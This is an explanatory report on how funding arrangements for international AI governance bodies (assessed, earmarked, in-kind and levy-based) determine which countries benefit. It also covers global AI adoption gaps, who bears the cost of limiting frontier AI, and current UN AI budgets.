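# How funding arrangements shape who benefits from international AI governance bodies

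## How money for an international body becomes benefits for countries

An international AI governance body is an organisation through which governments, sometimes with companies and charities, work together on the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence. A few exist already, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which governments founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and researchers and officials have proposed many others. The proposals tend to detail what the new body should do. Curl (2024) complained in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that they often leave out funding, although some call for budgets above $100 billion.

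How an international body is funded affects fairness as well as solvency. Two bodies with the same task and budget can help quite different countries, because funders usually gain some say over what the money buys and where it is spent.

### The work such a body might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that governments might want to perform together. Four involve science and technology: supporting research on AI safety, building expert consensus about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies in a few countries build. The other four functions involve rule-making: setting safety standards, helping countries put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

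For funding purposes, the work of an international AI body can be divided into five kinds, each similar to something governments already pay for. Scientific assessment brings experts together to establish what AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Coordination gives governments a place to align their national policies. Standards and inspection involve writing rules for developers and checking that they follow them, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Joint research pools money for laboratories and computers that few members could afford alone, as at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Spreading access brings AI systems, and the means to use them, to countries that would otherwise wait for them, as Gavi does with vaccines. In Curl's survey of comparable bodies, costs range from about $10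 million a year for the climate panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

Only some of international AI bodies' work moves technology from one country to another. Ho and colleagues judged that building consensus and distributing access help to spread beneficial technology, that joint development of frontier AI might, and that safety research and rule-making do not. But inspection can make a country safer even if that country pays almost nothing towards it.

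### Where the money comes from

The UN Chief Executives Board (2024), which brings together the heads of the UN's agencies, sorts the agencies' income into assessed contributions, voluntary core contributions, earmarked contributions and revenue from other activities.

An assessed contribution is a compulsory membership payment set by an agreed formula, and the scale of assessments is the table that fixes each member's share. UN members fund the organisation's regular budget this way, which is $3.45 billion for 2026 (Hendra 2026, *Cut to the Quick*). A voluntary contribution is money that a government, company or foundation chooses to give and may stop giving. The International Organization for Migration drew 95 per cent of its 2024 budget from voluntary contributions, according to Curl. A voluntary contribution is earmarked when the donor restricts it to a purpose, country or project. UNDP,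 the UN's development programme, received $4.6 billion in earmarked contributions in 2025. Core funding, whether assessed or voluntary, is money the body may spend on anything within its mandate. Some bodies also earn revenue from other activities. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, earned nearly a third of its 2023 income from royalties on the standards it publishes.

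Donors can also make in-kind contributions, which are goods or services such as computing time from a cloud company. They can combine their money in a pooled fund, where a common board decides on the grants. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works like this, and the UN has proposed a Global Fund for AI. Some funds raise their money through a replenishment, a periodic round in which donors pledge money for the next few years. The International Fund for Agricultural Development holds one every three years and combines it with weighted voting, so that members who give more have more votes (Baumann and Haug 2024, *Financing the United Nations*).

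Two other sources of money, levies and ownership shares, are mostly ideas so far for AI. A levy is a charge on companies or transactions whose proceeds go to an international purpose. *Position* (2026) argues for a token tax, a charge on the use of AI systems, which providers measure in small pieces of text called tokens. Ownership shares entitle governments to a return on a joint project or a company. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

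### Four steps from payment to benefit

Funding arrangements affect who benefits first by determining who pays. Under the UN scale, no member owes more than 22 per cent of the regular budget, and the minimum is 0.001 per cent. A small, poor country that receives anything at all will almost certainly receive more than it contributed. This depends on the largest contributors paying their dues. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their assessed dues, and Hendra reports that the United States owed the overwhelming majority of the arrears. If the money comes from a levy, much depends on which government has the power to tax. *Position* points out that countries where advanced chips are located can set tax rates on them, while countries that rent computing from abroad risk being left behind.

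Who controls the spending depends on the type of contribution. All members decide on the UN's regular budget, with one vote each. An earmarked contribution comes with a contract in which, Baumann and Haug explain, the donor can name the project, the place and even the organisation that carries out the work. Most money for the UN's development and humanitarian operations is earmarked. Core contributions made up only 18.8 per cent of it in 2023, according to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (ECOSOC, 2025). Across the whole UN system, the earmarked share rose from about 51 per cent in 2010 to around 61 per cent in 2023, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that reviews multilateral organisations. This seems to disadvantage recipients. At a June 2026 discussion summarised by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), Angela Heucher cited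 recent research in which earmarking measurably weakened recipient countries' ownership.

Large payers can influence assessed budgets too. In the 1980s, under American pressure, the General Assembly began to adopt its budget by consensus, although the UN Charter requires only a two-thirds majority. This gave the United States more leverage.

Control over spending matters because one mandate can cover very different purchases. Money for "AI capacity" might buy compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), licences for a commercial model, courses for civil servants, data in local languages, or conferences. Capacity-building is help that lets a country use, adapt, build or govern AI itself, so a licence that expires after a year barely qualifies. Purchases also benefit sellers. Curl suggests that a body might accept a donor's demand that its money go to vaccines, but might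 refuse a demand that they come from factories in the donor's own country. Some joint projects have a rule called geographical return, which gives a member's companies contracts in proportion to what the member pays in. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that donors and development banks help pay for compute in poorer countries, and pairs this with open standards and portable workloads, which would make it easier for users to change supplier.

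Countries must also be able to use what they receive. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Even where people are connected, one input is of little use without the others. A ministry with a large allowance of computing time but no engineers, for example, will leave most of it unused. Some obstacles are legal or commercial. In January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each excluded between six and nine UN member states from their services, including China and Iran.

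### The same 100 million dollars, twice

Suppose a body with the UN's membership runs a one-year, $100 million AI capacity-building programme. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* estimates that training a single large language model can cost $300–400 million, so the programme has too little money to create a frontier model, but it can pay for courses, internet connections and computing time. The table traces the money through two funding arrangements. The 22 and 0.001 per cent limits come from the UN scale, but the spending decisions are invented.

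| | Assessed contributions | Earmarked and in-kind contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All members by the UN scale, from $1,000 up to $22 million each | One government gives $70 million in cloud credits, which it buys from its own companies; a foundation gives $30 million in cash |
| Who controls spending | All members, with one vote each | Each donor, by contract |
| What the money buys | $60 million of courses and connections for the 60 poorest members; $40 million of computing time, open to applications from any developing country | Credits for ten middle-income partners, $7 million each; health projects in five of the 60 poorest members, $6 million each |
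| Which countries can use it | The 60 poorest use all the courses and connections but win only $4 million of the computing time; 20 better-equipped members win $36 million | Seven partners use all their credits ($49 million); three lack engineers and use $3 million between them; $18 million expires; the five poor members use their $30 million |

With assessed contributions, 80 countries gain something, and the 60 poorest gain an average of a little over $1 million each. When donors are in charge, only 15 countries gain. Five of the 60 poorest gain a lot and the other 55 get nothing, while the donor country's cloud companies keep the full $70 million, including payment for unused credits.

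A poor country that a donor favours is therefore better off under earmarking, and donors do send earmarked money to the poorest countries. In 2023 it covered 86 per cent of UN development and humanitarian spending in low-income countries, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2025), while core money covered 9 per cent in the least developed countries. However, much of that earmarked money pays for responses to wars and famines, and it is far from clear that donors would choose the same countries when funding computing time.

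The figures in the assessed column are also too optimistic. Baumann and Haug observe that UN development agencies use core money mainly to keep their administrations running and rely on earmarked money for programmes, so a real assembly might spend much of its $100 million on staff. If the largest payer withheld its share, $78 million would remain. Gifts are no safer, since some UN organisations had their funding cut by up to half in 2025, and MOPAN reports that the cuts were mainly to voluntary money.

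### What benefit sharing is for

Which version of the programme is better depends on the goal. Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. They find three motives among its advocates. Development agencies tend to want inclusive economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. Others care more about technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. Governments that host frontier AI companies often have geopolitical aims, such as winning allies and markets or persuading other countries to accept common safety rules.

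Benefits may also be shared because people are entitled to them. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to its invention. They give five grounds: human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the shared stock of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They accept that AI is not yet essential enough for human rights alone to establish a general claim to it. They also distinguish the claim to benefit from any right to a say in how the technology is governed. A cash payment could satisfy the claim to benefit without giving the recipient any influence, so the choice of what to share depends heavily on the motive for sharing.

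Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that could be shared. One is resources, meaning the inputs for building or adapting AI, such as compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Of the three options, sharing resources best serves self-determination. AI developers in the recipient countries benefit first, and other citizens benefit later from what those developers make. Frontier states have reasons to resist, because the inputs have military uses and their own companies cannot use chips that are sent abroad.

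Sharing access means helping people use existing AI systems, through subsidies, lower regional prices or open models that anyone can download. Price can matter a good deal. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the GovAI report, consider access relatively tractable. It can support growth, and it suits geopolitical aims well because the supplying country gains customers and perhaps diplomatic support. Its value for self-determination is more doubtful, because local firms can build their own products on a foreign model but depend on a supplier who may change the terms, unless they can download the model.

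Sharing financial proceeds means transferring part of the money that AI earns. Compancould pledge profits above a very high threshold (a windfall clause), or governments could tax AI profits and put the revenue into aid or a global fund. This option fits the growth motive closely because recipients can spend cash on whatever they need, whether clinics or chips, and it can go directly to the people in greatest need. Clare and colleagues warn of large practical obstacles and doubt that it would satisfy the wish to take part in AI development.

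One objection to all three options is that markets may spread AI without any help. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, prices for using leading models were falling fast, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open ones. If that continues, subsidies would often pay for access that people were about to get anyway, and a limited budget would be better spent on connections and training.

Dependence is the harder problem for countries that want self-determination. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around a promised benefit can end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws it, and that powerful states could use this threat to extract concessions. The source of the money affects this risk. The donor of the cloud credits in the example could end the programme by declining to renew a contract, whereas a member that stops paying its assessed dues still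 owes them and can lose its vote.

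## Who gains from frontier AI now, and who bears the cost of limiting it

How much a country needs from an international AI body depends on what it already gets from AI without one. People in poorer countries now use AI in large numbers, but a few rich countries and China have most of the computers and companies behind it. Limits on frontier AI would therefore affect countries very differently. For this reason, some argue that countries without frontier AI should get a share of its benefits before they accept any limits.

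### Use has spread further than ownership

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. But most of the world's people live in developing countries, so rates of use there can still be low. Two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about one in twenty in many low-income countries.

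Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The first two rows below come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The third comes from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the next edition.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
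|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has barely moved. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew slightly faster in relative terms in the South (about 5 per cent) than in the North (just under 5 per cent). Three readings in under a year are too few to show which trend will last. The estimates also count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who runs AI agents all day, so they probably understate how much more AI people in rich countries use.

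Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI. Language also matters. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict.

The countries where AI use is most widespread are not necessarily the ones that produce the most AI. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking of AI use, with 70.1 per cent of working-age people using it, while the United States came 21st with 31.3 per cent. Yet the United States dominates supply. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, measured by the power the facilities can draw, with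 67 per cent of it in the United States. The paper projects that the American share will reach 73 per cent in 2030, with China next at about 5 per cent and the ten largest national markets together holding 93 per cent. Texas alone would then have 12.1 gigawatts, almost as much as the whole world had in 2024. These figures cover only facilities the researchers could identify, so they may understate China's share.

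Even outside the United States, AI data centres often have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects in other countries, traced 56 per cent of the investment in AI projects to American operators and 19 per cent to domestic ones, and could not attribute the other 25 per cent. A government with an AI data centre on its territory may therefore still depend on a foreign company to run it. The chip industry is slightly more dispersed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but the firms that manufacture them are mostly Asian, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

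Profits are harder to trace because the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, found no reliable data on what companies earn from frontier technologies. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) therefore relies on market values and research spending. At the end of 2024, Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion, close to the yearly output of the entire African continent. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a company's value reflects many years of expected profits. In 2022, 100 companies carried out over 40 per cent of the world's business research and development. About half had their headquarters in the United States and 13 per cent in China, the only developing country represented. That total includes research on cars and medicines. In software and computer services, where most AI development happens, the American share of corporate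 research spending is above 80 per cent.

Countries that own no frontier AI can still gain from using AI. In Kiribati, AI monitoring of fisheries helped the government recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). In Mongolia, UNDP found that AI credit scoring had supported more than $70 million of loans to nearly 4,000 small businesses. Kanni Wignaraja, UNDP's regional director for Asia and the Pacific, called the Pacific examples real wins, but "wins within a system the Pacific did not design".

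AI could also make some poorer countries worse off. Many have grown by selling goods and services made with cheap labour, and UNCTAD warns that labour-saving technology could erode this advantage. UNDP similarly warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could undo some of the narrowing of gaps between countries over the past half-century. But UNDP also thinks AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by around two percentage points. Whether limits on AI would help or hurt a given poor country depends partly on which of these effects is larger there.

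### Who pays when governments limit AI

If governments required a licence to develop frontier AI, the rule would tend to favour companies that are already large. Suppose the testing, security and legal work for a licence costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a newcomer with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Since most of the large companies are American, the rule could help keep frontier AI development concentrated in the United States.

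An exemption for smaller models would protect most developers in poorer countries, who rarely try to train frontier systems. They could still lose out if licensing led to fewer suppliers and higher prices, or made companies less willing to publish models that anyone can download. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a set of proposals by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues to the G7 group of rich democracies, addresses a related problem with government purchasing. It calls for common standards for the AI systems that G7 governments buy, set at a level that suppliers in developing economies can meet.

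Delay causes a different pattern of losses. If governments paused the training of more capable models until they could test them properly, they would also postpone any medical or economic gains from those models. The places with the greatest needs could lose the most. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. They also recount how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. The family did this to protect its business, not for safety, but withholding a technology harms patients in much the same way whatever the reason.

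However, this argument depends on new models reaching poor patients quickly. For the nearly four billion people without the basics, the obstacle is a lack of electricity or an internet connection, and countries could still lay cables during a pause in frontier training. Existing models also have many uses that poorer countries have yet to adopt. At the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety but needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft profits from that spread, but his two statements are compatible if limits apply only to new frontier models. A pause would also give countries that rely on cheap labour more time to adjust. The poorest countries would probably lose little from a short pause. Their losses from a long one are much harder to estimate because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

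Export controls deliberately disadvantage chosen countries and sometimes harm others unintentionally. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs could previously use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

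Data-centre operators outside China would lose business under the rule if they could not get a licence. People with no connection to the dispute would lose out too. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models (the numbers learned in training), so anyone with suitable computers can run them. If Moonshot's schedule slowed, a start-up in Nairobi that builds on Kimi would wait longer for improvements. The start-up may also benefit from the added security if the controls slow a dangerous military competition, but the United States and its allies are the most obvious beneficiaries.

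Unrestricted growth also has costs for poorer people, because AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity. It expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026).

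That is a fall of two-thirds in the cheapest part of the market. More expensive memory raises the price of a $1,000 phone by a small percentage, but that of a $120 phone by a large one. Some of the missing 353 million phones will still go on sale at a little over $200, and some buyers will keep an old phone or find a used one, so fewer than 353 million people will go without. But people in poorer countries can often get online only with a cheap phone, and in South Asia women are already up to 40 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to UNDP. Slower construction of data centres could help people who buy cheap phones.

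Limits can also bring safety gains that are hard to confine to the countries that pay for them. If a rule stops a company from releasing a model that could disable banks, it protects banks in Barbados too. But the protection may be uneven. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), a UN news report, describes a brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of experts. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and in Caribbean creoles. Testing models mainly in English would miss some of those failures, and poorer countries would need money and trained staff to find them.

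### Benefits in return for accepting limits

The argument for offering benefits in return for limits starts from the fact that frontier states cannot easily restrict AI alone. Developers can rent computers elsewhere, as Chinese labs did before the November rule. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that countries outside the ten largest markets will have about 7 per cent of AI capacity in 2030, or roughly 3.4 gigawatts, which is more than it projects for China.

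An effective agreement might therefore require governments without frontier AI to inspect data centres, turn away unlicensed developers and perhaps give up plans for a frontier system of their own, all to control a technology whose profits go mostly to others. Their citizens might not welcome this either. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, though people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Governments without frontier AI could reasonably ask for something in return, as states did when they renounced nuclear weapons and obtained a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

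The argument also has a moral version. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that people may deserve compensation when others expose them to the risks of an advanced technology. A country with no AI companies shares the danger of a serious accident but receives little of the profit. On this view, its people have a claim to benefit from AI whether or not their country agrees to anything, so frontier states should not demand concessions in return. But nobody can enforce the claim, and a government may prefer a benefit with conditions to an entitlement that other states ignore.

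Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve a larger share than others and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would presumably have to share. They count something as a benefit only if people are actually in a position to enjoy it, and by this standard a free model does not benefit someone without electricity.

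Governments raised safety and benefits together at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. That year, 135 leaders raised worries about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put the measures into practice. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

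The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Nothing in the news reports suggests that poorer countries would refuse a safety framework without this support. But a government that cannot afford to test models can do little to implement a testing framework, so some of the spending would help with both AI capacity and safety testing.

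Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in an interview that a frontier lab should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. She wanted the power to end the service to be a condition of sale. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued similarly that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. Such terms would give a small state protections that investment cannot provide, namely compensation for harm and some control over a foreign system, even if the state received no chips.

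### Three replies

Some critics doubt that any deal is necessary, because markets and open-weight models such as Kimi already spread AI. The usage figures give this objection some support. AI gained hundreds of millions of users in developing countries within three years without an international body organising it, so it does not look like a private luxury. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the rapid uptake of consumer AI, but doubt that markets alone will build the necessary infrastructure everywhere or design products for people whom markets have long served badly. Someone must also pay for the computers that run downloaded models.

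The reply is weaker still once limits are in place, because it describes a world in which companies may sell and publish what they like. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would restrict one of the channels that critics rely on. Export controls could also slow that channel, as Moonshot's expectations suggest. If poorer countries lose open models because of a safety agreement, the fact that markets used to supply those models is a reason to compensate them.

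A more serious worry is that sharing capability spreads danger. A model that helps a hospital laboratory might also help someone make a weapon, and once its weights are public, no government can recall them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, list security among the main barriers to sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some knowledge should stay restricted. They want developers to deliver benefits more safely, through tools and services that improve people's lives.

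This is a convincing objection to sharing frontier weights or training methods. It has little bearing on phones, electricity, courses or the ability to test a model in Haitian Creole, and Bioni and colleagues argue that smaller, sector-specific models often suit public services better. But recipients who get services without the underlying capability still depend on the supplier. Bioni and colleagues call present access to AI "fragile and reversible" and propose binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continued service. These would leave frontier states less free to withdraw a service.

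Finally, poor states may have too little bargaining power to obtain any of this. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were absent from global discussions of AI governance. Many have since joined. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. But attending does not give them leverage, because ten countries could write rules covering 93 per cent of expected computing capacity, and the US government can pressure American operators in many of the others. Earlier promises have also disappointed. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that developing countries have supplied genetic material for medical research and usually not received the benefits in return, and that they remain far behind in space despite the UN's call for space exploration to benefit all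 humankind.

Some states are in a stronger position. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in April 2025, could demand access to frontier systems and help building its own. Rivalry between the United States and China may also create openings, since both want partners. Karim reported that more than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. Such offers can come without any agreement on limits, but recipients risk choosing a side and becoming dependent on it.

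Of the three replies, this one seems the strongest as a prediction, although it doesn't show that poor states deserve less. It also suggests that frontier states negotiating with one country at a time would tend to pay those whose refusal could hurt them, such as countries with huge markets or large data centres, and Barbados has neither. A common fund could protect small states by pooling their bargaining power, but India would have to stay in it even when it could get better terms alone.

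## What existing international bodies spend and what it buys

A common fund that could keep India and Barbados in the same body would be huge compared with the budgets of today's AI bodies. The UN office that coordinates work on digital technology, including AI, had $1.6 million from the regular budget in 2025, enough for a few staff, some meetings and some reports. By the best available estimate, an international body that enforced AI standards would cost at least 30 times as much, and one that shared AI's benefits would cost at least 600 times as much.

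### Estimating the cost of a new body

Those multiples rest on estimates by Curl, who reviewed the yearly budgets of 20 existing organisations. He sorted the organisations by function, using six categories from Maas and Villalobos, and gave a likely range of costs for an AI body in each category. The top of every range is ten times the bottom, so the estimates can be used to distinguish a $10 million task from a $1 billion one, but not to make much finer comparisons.

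| Function | Estimated cost per year | Difficulties besides raising the money |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI progress are unreliable |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Governments resist giving up decisions |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | Countries that control chip supply can set rules without it |
| Crisis response | $100 million–1 billion | Different emergencies need different specialists |
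| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies compete for the same chips and staff |
| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack internet access |

Other organisations' budgets can overstate or understate what an AI body would need. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) spends only $10 million a year, partly because its experts are volunteers, so its budget leaves out most of the work. Climate experts have called this model "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". The IPCC also publishes its main reports only every five to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. Curl therefore expects an AI panel to need a larger budget and to pay its experts.

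Existing bodies' budgets may be larger than an AI benefit-sharing programme would need. Gavi and the Global Fund need billions because they buy vaccines and diagnostic equipment. An AI programme could spend much less if it subsidised subscriptions or adapted existing models to local needs, but much more if it had to build internet connections first. The $1 billion minimum is probably too high for a programme of licences and courses, and even $10 billion a year might not be enough for one that also had to connect everyone to the internet.

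Curl's examples suggest that useful joint research could cost less than his range implies. The National AI Research Resource, an American programme for researchers outside industry, had an estimated budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, produced cutting-edge research while spending $30 million a year on computing. Research on AI's risks may be cheaper still, because it often involves testing and adjusting existing models rather than training new ones.

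A crisis-response body would overlap with existing organisations. Curl has in mind large cyberattacks, engineered diseases, and events such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world. The World Health Organization already knows more about health emergencies than a new AI body would, so he suggests giving some of the money to existing agencies.

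### What the UN pays for now

The UN's digital office grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which relied on voluntary contributions. The UN's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) lists $5.27 million in such contributions to the envoy's office between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave about a third of this, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave more than a quarter. In November 2024 the office had nine staff and two vacancies.

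UN members had asked for a permanent office that September. The Secretary-General then requested $2.7 million and 16 posts for 2025, with six converted from the envoy's office and ten new. The committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets opposed all ten new posts. It wanted a fuller map of the UN's existing coordination groups, to avoid duplication, and recommended building up the office in phases. Member states followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, so the new office began with only the six converted posts.

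Moving from voluntary to assessed contributions made the office's income more secure but not much larger. Voluntary contributions had averaged about $1.4 million a year, and the regular budget provided $1.6 million in 2025. The office can still raise voluntary contributions.

The office's budget did not grow in 2026 either. In May 2025, the UN's *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) included an extra $341,000 for the office's new duties. By September, with the UN short of cash, the Secretary-General had cut the request to $1.61 million, slightly below the 2025 level. The request came to about 47 cents for every $1,000 in the UN's regular budget. The UN's *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) provided for eight posts, no consultants, and $38,100 for staff travel, down from $133,100.

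Poorer countries have a particular interest in this office. UN officials told the advisory committee that small delegations would benefit from a single place to go for help on technology. However, all 16 planned posts were in New York or Geneva. Some delegations wanted a presence in the global South, but the committee put off both that question and the new posts.

The office's budget is only part of what the UN spends on AI. A 2021 survey of more than 40 UN bodies drew over 500 submissions about their digital activities. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, jointly run the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI with money from outside the regular budget. The ITU's overall budget would be a poor measure of its AI work, since the ITU also does other work, such as handling filings for the use of radio frequencies. According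 to Curl, fees for these filings, publication sales and similar charges brought in 20.9 per cent of its budget in 2024.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two more bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but gave them no new money. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General is to support both "within existing resources and mandates". The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

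Other UN panels have been included in requests for new money. In late 2024, member states considered nearly $800,000 for five disarmament measures, one of which would set up a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to a UN press release. The AI panel has almost twice as many members. Its supporters may have accepted the lack of funding to get an agreement. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still wanted robust capacity-building, according to the UN summary of the meeting.

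| Body | Money | People | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN digital office | $1.62 million approved for 2025; $1.61 million requested for 2026 | 6 posts in 2025; 8 requested for 2026 | Assessed contributions |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No amounts in its first report | 40 experts, with a secretariat inside the digital office | Existing UN resources and gifts |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No new UN money | Existing UN staff | Existing UN resources and gifts |
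| UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Outside the regular budget | Secretariat from the ITU and UNESCO | Extrabudgetary money |

The panel's named funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel has not published how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether the gifts were cash or services. They stress that this is not evidence that donors control the panel. But it is awkward for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies to be funded by three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth.

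The Dialogue costs little because it lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside other UN meetings. At the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a capacity-building network and two other initiatives (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Filling the fund would cost far more than announcing it.

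Travel to meetings is a real expense for poor countries. For a different working group, the UN budgeted $156,900 for 48 trips by members from developing countries, or about $3,300 each. At that price, bringing two delegates from each of the 118 countries that UN Geneva described as absent from global AI discussions to one meeting would cost about $770,000, nearly half the digital office's yearly budget. The General Assembly left this cost to voluntary donors, who can therefore influence which poor countries attend.

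### What more money would buy

A properly paid scientific panel would still be cheap. The UN budgeted $219,800 a year for one mid-level officer in Geneva. Paying each of the 40 experts half that sum for half their time would cost $4.4 million a year. Four meetings a year, at $3,300 per expert per trip, would add about $500,000. The total of $4.9 million, which excludes research assistants and translation, is close to the bottom of Curl's range.

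Even without this, the panel works quickly. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). But the panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, much of which comes from AI companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the preliminary report warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do.

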